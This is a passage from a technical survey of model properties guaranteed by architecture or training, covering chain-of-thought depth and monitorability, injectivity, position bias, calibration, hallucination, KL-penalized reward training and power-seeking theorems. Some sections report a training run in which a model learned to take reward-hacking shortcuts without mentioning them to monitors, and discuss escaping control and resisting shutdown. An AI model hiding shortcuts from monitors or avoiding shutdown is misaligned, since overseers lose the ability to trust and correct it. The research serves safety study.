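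Sheffield and colleagues consider this compatible with a real change. OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. OpenAI's own tests found Astra's chain of thought substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier models. Greater depth may be the cause, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

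### DiffusionGemma and the choice of readable points

The definition leaves open which points count as readable, and for some models this choice matters more than anything else in the calculation. Engels and colleagues studied one such model, DiffusionGemma, also from Google DeepMind. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, instead of writing from left to right. Between revisions, it passes on the text of the current draft and a non-text list of numbers for each position. Each list is an average of the numbers that represent the possible tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so it can represent several candidate words at once.

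If these lists are unreadable, the longest opaque calculation runs through all 48 revisions, and the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, each revision counts separately and the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the higher bound to about a third.

To find out which description fits, the researchers limited the lists to the eight most probable tokens at each position, or to tokens with a probability above 3 percent. Under either limit, the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real conversations. Under the 3 percent rule, more than 85 percent of the tokens matched or resembled words at or near that position in the final text, even in the first revisions.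 The lists therefore seem to contain mostly guesses about the final text. Under the eight-token rule, many tokens had no such connection, especially in late revisions. These may be noise, but the researchers could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

Reading only the final text can still miss a necessary step in the model's reasoning. In one test, the researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms and then replaced it, so a digit the calculation needed appeared only in the drafts. On a broader set of tests, however, reading the full response gave monitors about as much information for DiffusionGemma as for Gemma 4. The researchers suggest that this is partly because long answers take several blocks, which the model writes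 one after another in the ordinary way.

Of the two bounds, the higher is the stronger claim because the architecture guarantees it. The lower bound depends on how this trained model uses its lists. Engels and colleagues warn that other training, such as a large amount of reinforcement learning, could make a future model's lists much less readable.

### A definition that applies before training

Sheffield and colleagues, mostly at the research organization Redwood Research, wanted a measure that developers could determine before training, so they replaced the judgement about readability with conditions on the design and training recipe. A point counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and its outputs are still limited to tokens that got their meaning this way. The developer must also not have modified the model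 to treat those tokens as another kind of data. The researchers call this measure NLS depth, for the depth between points rooted in natural language.

This rule excludes a method in which developers give a model new tokens with no connection to human language and train it to reason with them. Such a model still passes its intermediate results through discrete symbols, but there is no reason to expect that people could read them. DiffusionGemma also counts as deep, since the lists it passes on are not tokens. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge evidence that researchers can often interpret those lists, but they expect the interpretation methods to work less well on larger models. Their classification is the safer one for judging what a design guarantees.

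They also simplified the gates. In their version, a gate can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a diagram can have at most 10^26 gates. For a standard transformer this gives approximately

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the length of the list at each position and S the length of the text. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, lists of 1,152 numbers and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed calculation gives 1,954. The March paper's bound for the same model was 4,490, more than twice as high. A depth figure therefore means little without the counting rules behind it, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

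By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. If training computation continues to increase fivefold each year, the researchers expect depth to grow by about 22 percent a year. A latent chain of thought with 1,000 steps would multiply depth by 1,000 at once.

The measure can also overstate a model's capacity for unwritten reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, gets about 12,200 of its depth from a routine that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. The routine has no learned weights, so it can hardly contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call its effect on the total a flaw in their definition.

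### What the text may still leave out

NLS depth stays the same if a model's chain of thought becomes garbled during reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because nobody can tell before training whether the garbling will happen. The architecture of a standard transformer guarantees that some sampled tokens must carry any sufficiently long calculation, but not that people can understand those tokens.

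Models usually write readable reasoning because pretraining taught them to imitate human text, in which words have their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a good reason to expect readable text as long as other training pressures are weak. Reinforcement learning rewards a chain of thought for leading to correct answers, whether or not a person can follow it, and a large increase in this training could make the reasoning less readable. Readability is therefore at best a recipe-level regularity.

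The text may also be incomplete. A model can leave unwritten any reasoning that fits within the depth of one forward pass, including a large amount of work done in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues hope that the most dangerous projects, such as a plan to escape a company's control, take too many dependent steps to fit. They accept that some harmful things take far fewer steps. For instance, a model may need only a few to notice that it can pass a program's tests without solving the problem.

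The guarantee also doesn't make the text faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for what the model does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from 2025 experiments. When models could do a task only with written reasoning, they had difficulty completing it without a monitor noticing. But these experiments concern particular models, and training can change how openly a model describes its actions.

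*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a change in a Google training run. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. A penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

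Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

This run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other runs. But in a comparable Google run, the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them.

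The penalty changed the model's weights but not its architecture, so the upper bound on its opaque serial depth stayed the same. A developer who relied on that bound, or looked only at the 61 percent fall, would have seen no sign that the model was hiding more of its shortcuts.

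## Properties present before training

Training data did not cause a property that an untrained network already has, but training can remove the property. For example, an untrained *microgpt* assigns roughly equal probabilities to all tokens, and this changes during training. Properties present before training can also affect its outcome. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, which may influence what training finds.

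To tell whether a property present before training remains afterward, researchers need either a proof that training preserves it or measurements from before and after. They have proved that training preserves injectivity, the property that different prompts leave a model in different internal states. They have only measurements for position bias, the tendency of some parts of a prompt to affect the output more than others.

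### Different prompts leave different internal states

A transformer predicts the next token from its final state, the list of numbers that the last layer returns for the last position. Several operations before that point discard information. Normalization, for instance, rescales each list to a standard size, so a list and its double give practically the same result. One might therefore expect some different prompts to produce the same final state.

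Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. With r(s; w) for the final state that prompt s produces under weights w, and w_T for the weights after T training steps:

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; w_T) ≠ r(s′; w_T), with probability 1

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution such as a bell curve. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The network's operations must also be real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a power series. Multiplication, softmax and the smooth functions in the Llama and Mistral models all qualify. *microgpt* uses a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which does not qualify because it has a sharp corner at zero.

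The proof starts with two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights:

h(w) = |r(s; w) − r(s′; w)|²

The prompts collide at the weights w where h(w) = 0. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve in a plane has no area. It is not zero everywhere if at least one weight setting separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off the layers separates them, because the final state then contains only the numbers for the last token and its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first difference and copy it to the last position. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so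 the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

Training could still undo this if a gradient step moved a whole region of possible weights into the collision set. Consider a model with one weight w and the loss w²/2. The gradient is w, so a step of size η changes w to (1 − η)w. With η = 0.1, every weight moves 10 percent closer to zero, but two different weights never become equal. With η = 1, every weight would become zero in one step. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the permitted steps can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot reduce a region with volume to one with zero volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after each step, and the argument about random starting weights applies again. The number of steps must be finite, however. In the example with η = 0.1, the weight after T steps is 0.9^T × w, which differs for every starting value but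 approaches zero for all of them as T grows.

The proof works for any choice of training examples at each step, so under its assumptions injectivity holds with probability 1 regardless of the data. Repeated training runs could not establish this. The architecture still does not guarantee injectivity, because "almost surely" allows exceptions that someone could build on purpose. For example, if a user edits a downloaded model so that two tokens have identical entries in the embedding table, swapping those tokens in a prompt no longer changes what the model computes.

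Developers usually train large models with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to Adam and other smooth update rules. The extension does not cover training with low-precision numbers or clipping, the common practice of capping the size of a gradient.

### Uses and limits of injectivity

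Safety researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, to detect something specific in a model's internal state, such as a harmful request. Injectivity implies that even when a probe fails, the state still identifies the prompt. If a safety test prompt differs from a real request by even one token, that difference also reaches the final state, so a developer can't assume that the model is unable to distinguish them.

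Injectivity also matters for privacy, because a company that stores a model's internal states is in effect storing its users' text. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the internal states at all its positions. Because of the causal mask, the state at position 1 depends only on the first token. The algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state, then does the same at position 2 with the first token known, and so on. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

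Recovery from the final state alone is much harder. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that injectivity means the problem has a single correct answer, but that finding it efficiently is difficult. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct 512-token texts from the final state. The decoder recovered 5.0 percent of the tokens for a trained transformer and 4.7 percent for an untrained one. For a Llama model with about a billion weights, it recovered 35 percent of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5 percent in 512-token texts. A larger decoder might do better, but a probe can evidently fail to recover information that is present in principle because extracting it is impractical.

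The theorem sets no minimum distance between distinct states, so they can be very close together. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected came from pieces of computer code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

The theorem's conclusion can't hold for all prompts on real computers, because they round numbers. The final state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so there are at most 2^65,536 different states. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, so some of these prompts must share a final state. The model accepts much longer prompts too. Nearly all such prompts are gibberish, and a colliding pair is unlikely to turn up by chance. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 ordinary prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any of six models.

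Coarser rounding of a model's internal states makes collisions easy to find. When von Strauss rounded the computed states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per number, the sample contained no collisions, but at 4 bits it contained 1,713 colliding pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they stored the weights of several models in 4 bits. Rounding the weights changes what the network computes but leaves the states at higher precision.

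von Strauss also worked out how much rounding is safe. Two states at distance m stay distinct if rounding moves each by less than m/2. For a list of d numbers, this holds whenever the rounding interval is below m/√d. The closest final states that Nikolaou and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart, so any interval below 0.62/64, or about 0.0097, would have kept all their prompts distinct.

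Even a large difference between states may have little effect on the model's output. In another experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues added a request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of 10,000 different Wikipedia passages. The final states were all clearly different, but the predicted next word was always "dog". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the full list of next-token probabilities almost surely differs as well, so the passages do affect the output, though perhaps only very slightly.

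Injectivity is a weak property. A function that assigned a random number to every prompt would almost surely be injective too, without representing anything about what the prompts mean. Injectivity therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will detect a warning in its prompt, let alone act on it.

### Position bias in an untrained network

Liu and colleagues (2023) gave language models several documents and a question whose answer was in one of the documents. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or end of the prompt and worse when it was in between, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Many have attributed this effect to attention biases learned in training or to the way models encode position. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a similar pattern from the causal mask and residual connections, both of which are in place before training. A residual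 connection adds a layer's result to a copy of its input instead of replacing the input.

When the weights are random, queries and keys have no systematic relation, so all the attention scores are close to zero and softmax gives every available position about the same share. In a prompt of four tokens, position 1 can attend only to itself, position 2 gives about half its attention to each of positions 1 and 2, and position 4 gives about a quarter to each of the four positions.

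After one layer, the last position therefore contains equal parts of all four tokens. In the second layer it again averages four positions, but by now each of them is a mixture. Token 1 is part of all four mixtures, while token 4 is part of only one:

token 1: ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52

token 4: ¼ × ¼ ≈ 0.06

The causal mask thus gives early tokens more weight, and adding layers strengthens the effect. Residual connections give the last token more weight, because part of it reaches the output without mixing. Suppose each of the two layers averages its attention result equally with a copy of its input. A quarter of the final result then bypasses attention in both layers, half goes through attention once, and a quarter goes through it twice. The weight of token 4, the last token, is therefore ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.06 ≈ 0.39.

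In general, let M be the table of uniform attention shares, I the plain copy and α the weight of attention in each layer. The influence of each token after H layers is then the last row of

((1 − α)I + αM)^H

| Layers | Weight of attention (α) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
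| 24 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 24 | 5% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

With two layers and equal weights, the influence curve is U-shaped, high at both ends and low in between. With equal weights and five or more layers, the rise at the end disappears, and after 24 layers the first token has almost all the influence. A deep network has a U-shaped curve only if each layer changes its input by a small amount, as in the last row.

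For long prompts, Chowdhury also derived a formula for attention without residual connections. At a fraction x of the way through the prompt, the influence relative to an even spread is

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With 24 layers, this is about 8 × 10^−27 halfway through a prompt. Chowdhury calls the middle a "factorial dead zone" on this basis, but that is too strong for real models. With residual connections, much of the influence passes through attention in only a few layers, so the dip in influence is far shallower.

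Chowdhury then measured how strongly a small change to each token's input numbers affects the output. In an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and prompts of 2,048 tokens, the ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the theory's prediction. Removing RoPE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys, made almost no difference because a random direction is still random after a rotation. Two untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position differently, had the same U-shaped curve.

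### Whether training removes the bias

In the untrained Qwen2 model, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one, compared with about 1,000 times in the pretrained version. Pretraining had also spread the last token's advantage over the final 10 to 15 percent of the prompt. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without any separator, the pretrained model, but not the untrained one, had sharp peaks of influence where one excerpt ended and the next began. In a separate run of 100 training steps from random weights, such peaks appeared within about 50 steps. The U-shaped curve remained beneath them, and its middle became relatively deeper.

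These measurements show that the bias was present before and after training, but not that the early bias caused the later one. Recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next word, so training on ordinary text might produce a bias towards them whatever the starting point. A direct test would use the same data to train a network that starts without the bias.

Chowdhury argues that the middle of the prompt also learns more slowly, because the training signal to each position weakens in the same proportion as its influence. This effect is probably smaller than Chowdhury suggests. All positions share the same attention weights, and during training the model makes a prediction after every token, so a token in the middle of a text is also the most recent token for one prediction.

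Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat the curve of influence by position as the result of opposing effects. The causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end. They do not claim that every combination gives a U shape. In ten pretrained models with 3 billion to 176 billion weights, they measured how much attention contributes at each layer and used this to predict the influence of each position.

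They scored each prediction by the average distance its influence would have to move to match the measured curve. This distance was 9 percent of the prompt's length, compared with 60 percent when they assumed that attention and the copy had equal weight in every layer. This fits the contrast between the last two rows of the table. But they measured the weight of attention in trained models, so their result reflects the combined effect of design and training. Chowdhury's measurements on untrained networks are better evidence of what the design does alone.

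Herasimchyk and colleagues also scaled the contribution of attention up or down in six models, and the bias shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. A developer could therefore change the U-shaped curve through the design. Training can also change it, because attention weights depend on content once the model has learned to match queries with keys. If the model's weights made one head always attend to a token in the middle, that token would have a large influence, so the architecture does not guarantee the U shape.

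In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) also conclude that neither the causal mask nor residual connections force a U shape on their own. They propose adding a penalty for uneven influence across positions to the training loss. In their small simulations, each intervention controlled the quantity it targeted, but some did not consistently reduce the disadvantage of the middle. Chowdhury suggests training on more tasks that depend on information in the middle of long prompts, but leaves open whether that would be enough. The bias is best understood as a default that ordinary pretraining did not remove in the models tested.

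### Instructions in the middle of a long prompt

An AI agent on a long task adds each action and its result to its prompt. Suppose a user tells the agent early on not to delete any backups. At first this instruction is close to the end of the prompt, but after hours of work it is in the middle, where it has less influence by default.

The agent may still follow the instruction. The influence curves are averages over ordinary text, in which few tokens are instructions, and a trained model may attend strongly to an instruction wherever it appears. A 1,000-fold difference in sensitivity to small changes also doesn't imply a 1,000-fold difference in the probability of obeying. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future work.

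If an agent obeys an instruction at the start of a short prompt, that is only weak evidence that it will obey the same instruction in the middle of a long one, so developers have to test the instruction at several positions and prompt lengths. The same applies to a model that monitors long transcripts for misconduct, since the misconduct may be far from either end. Repeating an important instruction near the end of the prompt is an easy precaution, but to prevent something like deleting backups, it is safer to withhold the permission altogether.

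Injectivity does not guarantee that an instruction in the prompt affects what the agent does. Removing the instruction would almost surely change the final state, but the change might be too small to alter the agent's actions.

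## What the training objective guarantees

Training moves a model's weights towards lower loss, so the trained model should have any property that every minimizer of the loss has, provided that training gets close enough to the minimum, the model's inputs resemble its training data, and later training does not undo the property. Calibration is the best-studied example of such a property.

### Why log loss favours calibrated predictions

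Suppose an opening in the training text continues with "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. A model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9, and it is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.611.

In general, let p(x) be the true probability of token x after some opening and q(x) the model's. The average loss, or cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

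Σ p(x) log(1/q(x)) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The first part is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1:

−KL = Σ p(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ p(x) (q(x)/p(x) − 1) ≤ 0

The loss is therefore lowest only when q = p. In the example, the entropy is 0.611, and a model with q = 0.9 adds a divergence of 0.154.

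The ideal model is therefore calibrated. Wherever it gives a token a probability of 70 percent, the true probability is also 70 percent, so the token comes next in 70 percent of those places. But a calibrated model can still predict badly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day. A *microgpt* that ignored all earlier letters and always gave each letter a probability equal to its overall frequency would also be calibrated.

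### Calibration short of the optimum

Real training searches only the functions that one architecture can compute. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that this restriction alone can leave the lowest-loss model miscalibrated. Their example is logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. Half the cases are "no", with a measurement x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the two groups overlap, between −1 and 1, the true probability of "yes" is 50 percent. But the curve with the lowest log loss rises through this region and gives about 67 percent at x = 0.5. A flat line at 50 percent, which logistic regression could also produce, would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

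A model can be calibrated without fully minimizing its loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for adjusting its probabilities would lower its loss. If a model is right only 60 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 70 percent, changing 70 to 60 would lower its loss in those cases by about 0.02. Logistic regression can't make this correction without changing its other predictions, but a large network can. The researchers expect a well-trained network to have made it already.

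They also prove a version for approximate calibration. For squared loss, it implies that a model whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible has a calibration error of at most √ε by their measure. This bound holds even if no weight setting minimizes the loss exactly.

The loss in these results is the loss on new data. Some earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets so closely that a lower training loss no longer meant a lower loss on new pictures, and they were poorly calibrated. Language models train on so much text that their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

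Next-token calibration is of limited use when many wordings express the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

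Base models that reasoned in writing before answering were poorly calibrated on mathematics. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100 percent of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that to become more or less confident in an answer, a model has to change the probabilities of its first words, so it must be able to predict its answer before writing anything. It usually can't do this when the answer depends on a long calculation. They tested this explanation by training a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The more accurately the add-on predicted a model's distribution, the better calibrated that model tended to be.

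### Where calibration fails

The training loss does not constrain a model's predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so the model may be badly calibrated there. Even on familiar inputs, errors can cancel out across topics. Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 70 percent and is right 90 percent of the time about history and 50 percent about medicine. It is calibrated on an equal mix of the two but overconfident about medicine. The ideal model also matches its training text even where the text is false. If 80 percent of the text on some point repeats a misconception, so will 80 percent of the ideal model's answers.

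Post-training can remove calibration because much of it uses objectives other than log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base and instruction-tuned versions, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show a similar change. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not after it.

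### Why calibrated base models make things up

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai and Vempala argue that calibration causes some hallucinations. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose the training text contains only true statements of this kind, and 20 percent of them appear exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the probability that the next statement from the same source will be new. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20 percent of its probability to new statements. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous. An unknown birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of the 20 percent therefore goes to false statements.

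Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound. If no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, then with a probability of at least 99 percent, a model trained on n statements satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to cover prompts and answers such as "I don't know". They did this by comparing writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training distribution and half false ones picked at random. Use the model to classify them by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements and m the share of the mixture that the model misclassifies, then

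error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements. The bound holds because both kinds of misclassification lead to false output. Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/E, so a model that accepts many of them also generates many. If the model rejects true statements, a matching amount of its probability must lie below the threshold, where almost everything is false. δ is small after pretraining, because otherwise scaling all the accepted probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

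Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of answers, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know", though it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic, or on facts that appear several times in the training text.

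Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show in the same framework that even an uncalibrated model will very probably hallucinate if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. More data alone does not solve the problem. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for lunches and birthdays but not for sums, where a model can work out the answer.

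### Grading and guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right has a higher average score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

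They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then scores on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if c > t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points. A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better answer.

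Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark to penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and reports the percentage it answered wrongly, instead of declining or answering in part. In late 2026 this rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 it was roughly 70 percent. Claude answered 68 percent of all the questions correctly and scored 46 points on a measure that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so it must have answered about 22 percent wrongly, out of the 32 percent it didn't answer correctly (22/32 ≈ 0.69).

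Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 points on the same measure. Together with its guessing rate, this implies that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore beat it under ordinary grading, but loses when wrong answers are penalized.

Large language models are usually pretrained on next-token prediction, yet they guess at different rates, so that objective evidently does not fix how often the finished model guesses. The rates don't show what causes the differences, because the models also differ in data, architecture and post-training. Each rate also covers a different set of questions, because it includes only those the model failed to answer correctly.

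### The optimum of reward training

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep a model close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Let π be the policy in training, π₀ the reference, r(x) the reward for response x and β the strength of the penalty. The objective to maximize is

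J(π) = average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

To find the optimum, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) starts from a candidate:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β × (log π*(x) − log π₀(x) + log Z). When this replaces r(x) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

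Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 0.01 under the reference policy, every other response has the same reward, and the harmful one has a reward 5 lower. With β = 1, its weight becomes 0.01 × e^−5, or about 0.000067, while the others keep a combined weight of 0.99. Its new probability is therefore about 70 in a million. Halving β reduces this to about one in two million. No positive β makes it zero, because softmax gives every response a positive probability under the reference policy, and multiplying that by an exponential keeps it positive.

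The same formula magnifies mistakes in the reward. If the grader wrongly scores the harmful response 5 points higher than the others, that response's probability rises from 1 percent to 60 percent.

The optimum also depends on the reference policy, and therefore on the earlier training run. If another run produces a base model that gives the harmful response a probability of 0.0001, ideal reward training reduces this to about 0.0000007. Training divides the odds of the response by 148 in both models, so one remains about a hundred times as likely as the other to produce it. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy.

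Reward training can also make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose the model gives one answer 60 percent and another 40 percent, and these are also their true chances of being correct. If a correct answer earns one point, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of 92 percent, although it is still correct only 60 percent of the time:

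0.6 × e^6 / (0.6 × e^6 + 0.4 × e^4) ≈ 0.92

Actual training may end far from π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. Stopping early limits the total change but does not ensure that each response has the probability given by the formula. The optimum also does not constrain the model's behaviour on prompts that this training did not include.

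### Power-seeking

A well-known argument about advanced AI is that agents with almost any goal will try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both are useful for most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim for optimal policies.

If an agent can either shut down, which is one final outcome, or continue and then choose among three others, there are 24 ways to assign four different reward values to the four outcomes. Shutdown has the highest reward in only 6 of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters. The theorems generalize this count to cases where one action leaves open a set of outcomes that contains a copy of everything another action leaves open. For most reward functions, the first action is then at least as likely to be optimal as the second, where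 "most" means at least half of the ways to reassign rewards among outcomes.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best result an agent can get from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, continuing has a power of 0.75 in this example and shutdown has a power of 0.5. But an action that leads to a state with more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one environment in the paper, an action that leads to a state with a power of 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than an action that leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The theorems therefore depend on assumptions about how the environment's options are arranged. They also assume that the agent can observe the environment fully.

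The main objection to applying these results is that a trained network is not an optimal policy for a known reward. Training stops short of the optimum, and a network that earned high rewards in training may behave differently in new situations. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses the first problem by extending some results to nearly optimal policies.

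*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, gives a broader reply that doesn't assume optimality. It requires only that a decision-maker be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. In one of the paper's examples, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B, even though the decision-maker isn't maximizing anything. The result does not apply to a decision-maker that always chooses A, because it is not retargetable. When B is the larger set of outcomes, such as everything an agent can do if it stays switched on, most parameter settings lead a retargetable decision-maker to choose from B.

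This answers the point about optimality but weakens the conclusion. An agent that picks one of the four final outcomes at random also avoids shutdown three times out of four, even though it has no drive for power. The count also gives every reward assignment equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately and can choose one of the 6 that favour shutdown. Because the theorems concern most objectives rather than a specific one, they don't give the probability that a particular model will resist shutdown.

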